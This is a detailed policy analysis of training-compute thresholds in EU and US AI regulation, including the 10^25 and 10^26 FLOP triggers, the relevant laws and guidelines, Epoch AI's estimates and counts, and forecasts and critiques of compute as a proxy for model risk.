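Like Epoch, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold sooner with the same chips.

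Public estimates are still useful. If a model's estimate is 5 × 10^25 operations and its developer never notified the Commission, a regulator has good reason to ask why. If the developer broke its duty to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. Journalists and researchers can make the same comparison. Estimates are also the only way to see how many models a different threshold would cover, since developers' notifications go to the Commission, not the public.

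### Smaller models and modified ones

The European Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, after a month of public consultation and advice from experts at the Joint Research Centre. They add a second compute figure to help determine which models count as general-purpose at all, and so which providers have the basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission usually considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

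The Act itself contains no such number. Its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters that developers trained on a large amount of data, and the Commission converted that description into compute. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after a great deal of training:

**10^23 ÷ (6 × 1 billion) ≈ 17 trillion tokens**

DeepSeek used less text than that, 14.8 trillion tokens, to train the much larger V3. A company could therefore train a billion-parameter model on several trillion tokens and stay under the threshold. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in the consultation. It raised the threshold because it had removed models that universities and non-profits trained purely for research from its reference examples. The Commission explained in a footnote that the Act wasn't aimed at them.

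The 10^23 figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A smaller model can be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and chose it largely because developers can calculate it fairly easily.

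Many companies adapt other people's models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's responsibilities for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. By comparison, DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 0.2% of the chip-hours for the whole run. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach a third at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

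If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. To meet the basic duties, the company has to document only its own changes.

This rule is harder to apply than the main threshold because the company modifying a model needs the original developer's compute total, which is often secret. If it can't find out or estimate the total, it has to use a third of the relevant threshold instead: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a third of that would be 3.3 × 10^25, ten times the fallback for a model with systemic risk. The company would therefore have good reason to look up Epoch's estimate, but relying on it alone would be risky. Even with Epoch's best grade, the true value could be three times as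 high, whereas the Commission accepts an error of only 30% from developers.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so companies have a strong incentive to follow them.

### The law in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, makes dozens of changes to the AI Act but does not amend Article 51, which sets the threshold. The changes include postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028 and banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

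Under the same regulation, the Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can also block a particular change within three months of being notified of it, and can extend that period by another three months. A new threshold would therefore normally take effect at least three months after the Commission decided on it.

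The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and planned to leave work on the other criteria for systemic risk until later, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then.

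The duties tied to the threshold have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4, so OpenAI may never have to tell the Commission whether training it took more than 10^25 operations.

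## The 10^26 threshold in US orders, export rules and state laws

American rules on AI have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden introduced it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and officials and legislators then reused it in a proposed reporting rule, an export control and several state bills. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York enacted laws with the same threshold later that year.

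| Measure | Compute trigger | Other condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked |
| Commerce Department reporting rule (2024) | More than 10^26 | None | Proposed only |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 or more | Developer hasn't published the model's weights | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
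| California's SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million, in the version legislators passed | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The clearest trace of a tracker in any of these measures is a single footnote to Epoch, which supports a claim about small businesses.

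### What the executive order required

Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Commerce was supposed to decide which models met that description and update its definition regularly. Until it did, the order (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

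Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The reporting section required only the results, and until the government issued guidance on testing, it covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, instead described the section as requiring companies to carry out the tests.

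The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model on their computers. It again set 10^26 as the interim threshold.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The trigger was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations *per second*, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in about a month:

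**10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 40%) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days**

The 10^26 threshold for models is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story about these thresholds, describes it as 10^26 operations per second. That is a million times the speed at which a cluster became reportable, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the order would never apply to anyone.

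### Was 10^26 set just above every existing model?

Biden's officials are commonly said to have chosen the number to exempt every existing model and cover the next generation. Estimates available at the time fit this explanation well. Epoch's public chart put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI reported a rumoured figure of about 2 × 10^25 and no known released model above 10^26.

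Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was very uncertain, but GPT-4 would exceed the threshold only if the estimate were too low by a factor of almost five. Under the assumptions used earlier for the EU threshold, the chance of that is about 1% if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, 6% if within a factor of five, and 23% if within a factor of 31, the margin Epoch allows for speculative estimates. It was therefore more certain that GPT-4 fell below the US threshold than that it exceeded the EU one.

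The threshold didn't leave much room for growth. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the largest training runs had then grown 4x a year, a run would have reached 10^26 after about 13 months, shortly before Biden signed the order. It actually took longer, probably because GPT-4 was so large for its time. As late as September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

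The order gives no reason for either figure. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the United States adopted different thresholds without elaborating on their reasons. The Associated Press reporter wrote that people who had crafted such rules saw them as an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from the next generation.

The best statement from a legislator is about SB 1047, the California bill that reused the 10^26 threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that regulating above 10^26 was a clear way to exclude many models known to be unable to cause critical harm. He added that existing public models had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and would not be covered. This confirms the common explanation for SB 1047 and makes it more plausible for the order. In his remarks in the story, Wiener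 doesn't mention Epoch or any other source of compute estimates.

Even if the explanation is right, it would be hard to show that Epoch's estimate mattered, because officials would have needed only its order of magnitude, as with the EU threshold. Biden's officials had also negotiated voluntary safety commitments with OpenAI, Google and other leading developers that July, so they could have asked the companies instead, an option most legislators lack.

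A threshold chosen this way marks the limit of what developers have already tried. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports this approach, arguing that it would be prudent to test every model above GPT-4's level. GPT-4 couldn't design biological weapons, but a successor might, and new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

Critics mostly dispute the link between compute and danger. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* points out that a model's abilities also depend on its data and design, and its risks on how people use it. These are good reasons not to treat 10^26 as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons not to use it to decide which models to examine first,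 which is closer to what Biden's order did.

### The footnote to Epoch

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting version of the reporting duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Anyone in the United States who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, would have to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce left biological models to a separate survey.

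Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Commerce also proposed that developers count this step as two operations, as Epoch's formula does. A developer that counted it as one could have halved its total and stayed under the threshold with a model trained with almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The proposal cites Epoch in its part on small businesses. American agencies have to analyse how a new rule would affect small businesses unless they certify that the effect won't be significant. Commerce certified this, partly on the grounds that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. A footnote to that claim cites "Tracking Large-Scale AI Models", an Epoch article from April 2024.

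This is a citation, the weakest of the three grades of evidence. Epoch published the article more than five months after Biden signed the order, so it couldn't have influenced the choice of 10^26. Commerce's certification about small businesses would also have been sound even if Epoch had found a dozen models above the threshold. Commerce defined a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about three times that, or $140 million, at the 2025 prices used earlier for the EU threshold.

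Commerce may have cited Epoch because it needed a figure it could publish. In January 2024 the department had sent a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act to companies it believed were developing such models, so it should have had better information than any outsider. But the Act generally requires it to keep the answers confidential. That may also be why it gave such a vague estimate of the number of companies above its thresholds for models and clusters, "between zero and 15".

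The rule was still a proposal that November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Two months later, Trump revoked the order the rule was meant to carry out.

### Export controls and investment rules

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on AI chips and, for the first time, on AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send another country the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the exceptions, which let companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories export such weights to most of the world if they stored them securely.

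The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. That explains why it used compute, but not why it chose 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* describes the controls as applying to the "next generation" of models, which again suggests a threshold just above the existing ones.

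The Framework sensibly exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting exports of a model when a better one is free to download. As open models improved, the control would have loosened without anyone amending it. If BIS measured power by compute here too, exporters would have needed to know how much compute was used to train the largest open model. Some developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, publish enough to work this out, and Epoch's database would have been the obvious source for the rest.

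The limits on chips also depended on a forecast. BIS capped the computing power that approved data-centre companies from most countries could install, and set the caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. To calculate such a cap, an official has to assume a growth rate. If clusters grow as fast as training compute, a 12-month lag puts the cap at a quarter of the size needed if growth is 4x a year, and a fifth if it is 5x. Gibson Dunn's account doesn't give the source of BIS's forecast. If BIS used Epoch's trend, this would be a case of calculation, with much larger consequences than the footnote about small businesses.

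The Framework never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department began to rescind it, according to the law firm Akin (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

The Treasury Department uses thresholds below 10^26 in its rule on American investment in Chinese AI. Since January 2025, it has banned certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biological models. Investors must also notify the Treasury about certain deals involving systems above 10^23. Biden's reporting rule was about models that nobody had built yet. Lower thresholds make sense for the investment rule because it is meant to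 slow a rival that is behind, so it has to cover less advanced models.

### SB 1047 and the $100 million condition

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test whether those models could cause critical harm, take precautions and be able to shut them down. The first version identified the models by compute. By the time the legislature passed the bill, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered.

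A dollar condition is meant to reassure small companies. A compute threshold initially excludes them too, because they can't afford that many operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists this as an advantage of such thresholds. But as computing gets cheaper, small companies become able to afford enough operations to cross a fixed threshold. A $100 million condition is therefore more reassuring than a threshold of 10^26 operations to a start-up worried about being regulated in 2030.

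Legislators had two sets of public estimates of training costs in 2024: the AI Index's figures, published in April and based on cloud rental prices, and Epoch's lower amortised figures, published within weeks. The bill used the cloud-price method, requiring developers to value their compute at average cloud prices at the start of training. Under Epoch's preferred method, a typical run would have been valued at about half as much, and the law would not have covered some developers because they owned their chips.

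The $100 million figure falls between the AI Index's cost estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but that is weak evidence that anyone took it from the Index. It's a round number, and OpenAI's chief executive had already used it when describing GPT-4's cost.

According to most estimates from the time, the new dollar condition made no difference at first, because nearly any model that met the compute condition in 2024 would have met it too. Training with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $370–380 million at the AI Index's cost per operation, or about $140 million with newer chips. Only Clark's optimistic calculation puts the cost below $100 million, and only without the margin for mishaps.

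Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The dollar condition didn't resolve that objection, because it only narrowed the group of large models further.

### How compute and dollar conditions drift apart

When a law requires both conditions, the higher of the two decides who is covered:

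**effective threshold = 10^26 FLOP or the compute that $100 million buys, whichever is greater**

The table starts from a price of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, the rate in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

| Years later | Price of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
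| 0 | $140 million | 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 | $77 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $42 million | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6 | $23 million | 4.3 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

After a little more than a year, the dollar condition starts to determine the effective threshold and raises it steadily. This hardly helps the leading developers, whose training runs keep getting more expensive because they increase their compute much faster than its price falls. At growth of 5x a year, a developer that started at 10^26 would reach 6 × 10^28 after four years, far above either condition. The dollar condition helps companies that reach 10^26 several years after the leaders, which is presumably what its supporters wanted.

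Better training methods are a bigger problem for both conditions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. At that rate, a developer could match the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With cheaper chips as well, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $12 million, leaving the second model far below both thresholds.

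A law meant to give legislators an early look at new abilities can ignore models that only catch up with earlier ones. Those models are the main concern if the law is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, a purpose for which neither the 10^26 FLOP nor the $100 million threshold was designed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models this second case and finds that falling costs steadily enlarge the group of people and organisations with a reason to acquire a given ability.

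A fixed compute threshold may also influence how developers train their models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that companies will stop just below it to avoid regulation, and release models that make more errors than they would have with further training. This is possible for a company near the threshold. The leading companies would have to give up most of the compute they now use to stop at 10^26, and complying with a transparency law would surely cost them much less.

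Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model, also complicates the threshold. Under SB 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new one. That is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Framework set a limit of 25% of the original compute for fine-tuning in certain locations, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), and the European Commission uses a third. Only SB 1047 used a fixed number of operations, so larger models would have exceeded its limit with a smaller share of their original compute, such as 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

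### California's expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. One of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, co-directed Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report that June.

The draft favoured compute thresholds, combined with other measures, over thresholds based on traits of the developer, such as its size. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, agreed in its comments but wanted more emphasis on updating. It argued that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to change. An outdated threshold could cover large models that have turned out to be harmless while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous.

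SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows part of this advice. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and gives all developers of such models some safety and transparency duties. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a company-wide safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

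The revenue condition is a threshold based on the developer, the kind the experts liked less, but the law uses it only to decide which frontier developers get the heavier duties. Revenue is easier to measure than training cost, because a company knows its revenue exactly and nobody has to decide whether to use rental prices or count failed experiments.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build, though. A start-up with few customers could spend several hundred million dollars of its investors' money on a training run and avoid the heavier duties. California's legislators wrote in the law that models from smaller companies might also pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed.

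The compute threshold remains contentious. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The industry group Chamber of Progress called the threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". Both descriptions are fair, though the number was easy to defend in 2023 as the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. No existing model reached the threshold then, but the largest training runs had probably passed it by the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

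California's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition still reflects technical developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. Epoch's estimates would be an obvious source of evidence. California could also require developers to disclose their own compute totals, which would be better evidence.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of frontier models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that the version legislators passed covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from one that met both conditions, which closes the gap that the EU leaves open by exempting teacher models. Legislators in Arizona proposed a bill with the same three criteria.

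Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the dollar condition may change before the act takes effect in January 2027.

Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, so the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York could remain in force alongside a federal system.

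The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Regulators couldn't enforce such a limit by counting operations, because better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. They would need a measure of capability that stays comparable from year to year. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious candidate, but a limit based on it would be as sensitive to small differences in score as the estimates of China's lag are.

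## Counts of models above the thresholds and proposals to change them

Once a compute threshold becomes law, regulators need to know how many models exceed it to plan their work. Developers report their own totals to the European Commission, not to the public, so almost everyone else depends on Epoch AI's data. The law has also affected what Epoch counts. Epoch lists models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its *Data on AI Models* defines "large-scale" models as those above 10^23 FLOP, noting that some regulatory frameworks use the same number.

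### A forecast for 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The range is a 90% interval. Kumar did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Manning works. They used Epoch's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and went through five steps:

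1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Epoch's data implied growth of 6.3x a year, while a forecast that Romeo Dean made for the scenario *AI 2027* gave 3.4x. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1x.
2. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
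3. They set the largest training run of each year at between 5% and 50% of all training compute, with a middle value of about 16%.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the middle case, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90% of it, models 10 to 100 times smaller get 9%, and so on.
5. They drew models at random from each size group until they had used up the group's compute, then counted those above the threshold. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

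In the middle case, the method reduces to a simple formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

**new models above the threshold each year ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ largest run's share of training compute**

If the largest run of 2025 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 16% of the total, the formula gives ln(30) ÷ 0.16, or about 21 new models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22.

The formula also explains why the forecast accelerates without growing exponentially. Each time the largest run grows 4.1x, the yearly number of new models rises by about nine. The medians imply 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

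The forecast number of models depends heavily on the largest run's share of total compute. With the same total compute as in the example, there would be only about nine new models above the threshold if the largest run took half of it, and about 45 if it took 5%. The forecast is therefore largely a guess about how many companies will be able to afford training runs near the frontier.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% range. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, however, which weakens this evidence. Some of the ranges were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, when the true count was 54. The result for 2024 is more encouraging because they had left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, though Kumar and Manning did supply the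 size of the year's largest model.

The forecast includes models that developers never offer in Europe and leaves out models that other companies have modified, so it isn't an estimate of how many models the EU will regulate. The omission probably matters little so far. According to the legal news service Out-Law News, the EU's AI Office assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk rules.

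### Epoch's projections for 10^26

A month later, Epoch AI published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which concentrates on 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold. Epoch started with the largest training run instead of total compute, and estimated that run's compute by multiplying hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and how many would come within a factor of ten of the largest, and distributed the rest across smaller amounts of compute according to the historical pattern.

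Epoch varied three of these inputs to make a conservative and an aggressive scenario:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

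Epoch's median forecast for the end of 2026 is about 30 models above 10^26, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. The gap widens by the end of 2027, when Epoch's median is 80 and Kumar and Manning's is 47.

The two forecasts agree on 2026, but this is only mildly reassuring because both use Epoch's database and the forecasters had read each other's work. Ben Cottier of Epoch commented on Kumar and Manning's paper, and Dean, who supplied Kumar and Manning's growth figure, commented on Epoch's paper.

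The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, roughly as much as the highest forecast Epoch AI found for *all* AI in 2030. Epoch called this plausible but unlikely. The conservative scenario already looks too low on investment. In it, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, but Epoch now puts the capital cost of one data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The comparison is rough, because the $35 billion covers more than chips and Anthropic may not use the whole site for one training run.

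Epoch thanked an official at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for "support and input throughout the project". So at least one government took an interest in the forecast while Epoch was still making it, though it's unclear what the department used it for.

### What Epoch has counted

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, and the newest models on it date from mid-2025. Twelve companies is more than the "handful" that the Commission described, as Clark had predicted in 2024. But the number of models depends on how much evidence one requires:

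| Models included | Count |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
| Low-precision estimates as well | 23 |
| Speculative entries as well | 33 |
| Models that Epoch believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out | 55 |

Eight of the 33 models have no compute estimate. Epoch included OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough hardware. Epoch's interactive chart shows only models with an estimate, so an official who counted the points above the line would miss these eight.

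Of the 25 models that have a figure, 13 are below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate by a factor of three could put any of them under the threshold. One of them, Inflection-2.5, is included because of a judgement call. The start-up Inflection said that the model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch entered 10^25 FLOP instead, because the model outperformed an earlier one for which Inflection had reported that amount.

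Estimates from benchmark scores are especially risky near the threshold. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven tests it published, the estimate was above 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was below. Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25.

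Despite these problems, the total of 33 is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their medians rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which would put the count at about 34 in mid-2025.

Epoch's list has only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch has since put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, which brings the count to three. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were seven (Kumar and Manning) and ten (Epoch). Missing information probably explains most of the shortfall. In 2026 Epoch still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If training compute has kept growing 5x a year, there should be larger runs that Epoch can't estimate.

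Counts also differ because people define a model differently. Epoch counts training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. Its forecast covers only notable models, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at lower compute thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. As the largest training runs grow, 10^25 FLOP will become an ordinary size, and counts of notable models will miss more of the models above it.

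### Twelve models, or more than 30

These figures are easy to misreport. In April 2026, a compliance-news site, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), reported that, according to Epoch, 12 models exceeded the EU threshold. Less than two weeks later, the site's *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported a surge to more than 30. By mid-May, the site was again reporting 12.

There was no surge, because Epoch had already announced its 30th model above the threshold in April 2025, a year earlier. The "12" may originally have been a count of companies. Epoch's list has 12 developers, and Longterm Wiki, a site that summarises other people's research, says that "12 organizations" have trained models above 10^25 FLOP.

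The May article also put the growth of frontier training compute at about 44x a year since 2023. Epoch's figure is roughly 5x a year since 2020. Three years of growth at 44x a year would multiply compute by about 85,000. Starting from GPT-4, that would give 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch's figure as 4.4x, so the 44x may be 4.4x with the decimal point left out.

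The site warned that it had no working link to the source and that the jump from 12 to 30 needed confirming, but it still told compliance teams that their legal exposure had more than doubled. The jump never happened, and a company that relied on the site could have hired lawyers unnecessarily.

### What the Commission's experts advised

A study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission uses Epoch's data to forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its estimates range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning an office's staffing. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 51 to 119 models for the end of 2026 would have been far more useful.

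Erben and colleagues mainly recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require regulators to keep raising it. They rejected the alternative of covering every model above a fixed level of ability. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and would soon have more models than they could examine.

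They therefore recommended moving the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with permanent expert staff to watch for changes between reviews. They also suggested publishing in advance how the threshold was likely to change, so that a new rule wouldn't surprise a company halfway through a training run.

Frequent reviews would be essential, because if the largest runs grow 5x a year, they would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 17 months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, which is within the study's target, but 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

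Erben and colleagues acknowledged that compute has weaknesses as a measure, and wrote that the link between capability and *pre-training* compute had already weakened. Developers now get large gains from later stages of training. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on post-training, compared with 0.2% of the chip-hours for V3. Reasoning models also improve their answers by using more compute when they are run, and training totals don't include that compute. Text written by other models complicates the count further, because a model may make ten or a hundred attempts to produce one good training example.

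Erben and colleagues describe two developments that would be more serious. The first is that developers might stop training bigger base models and improve existing ones with little additional compute, in which case regulators could learn almost nothing from compute. The second is that training methods might improve faster than compute grows. They saw no sign of the first in 2025 and considered the second more pressing.

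The Commission followed this advice only in part. Its guidelines, like the study, call for developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and allow for a margin of error. But the study advised against counting the compute used to generate general-purpose artificial data, partly because it is hard to attribute to one model, and the Commission counts it unless the data is publicly accessible. For a model made by merging others, the study advised counting only the compute of the largest, while the Commission adds up the compute of all of them. The Commission also hasn't adopted the recommended threshold of 10^26. The Joint Research Centre's experts may well have informed the guidelines, as the Centre states, but the Commission clearly didn't defer to them on every point.

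### Is compute still a good proxy?

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is the best-known critique of compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The study for the Commission answers Hooker point by point, but Heim is one of its four authors, so it isn't neutral.

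Hooker mainly objects that compute predicts ability less and less reliably, because small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a smaller model individually. They are right, but relying on this power means accepting that the threshold will miss some models that matter, and it works only if the Commission notices them.

Hooker also calls the numbers arbitrary. Erben and colleagues agree that legislators should explain them, and argue that choosing the top 10 to 20 models provides a justification. That method gives a reason for a threshold's level based on how many models a regulator has time to examine, but it doesn't show whether the 21st model is safe.

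There is a better answer to the complaint that nobody knows how to count operations in unusual kinds of model, because a developer can multiply chips, time and utilisation whatever the model's design. Hooker's last objection, that a fixed number soon goes out of date, has held up best. The study's remedy is constant adjustment, but the EU has not changed its 10^25 threshold in the three years since legislators agreed on it.

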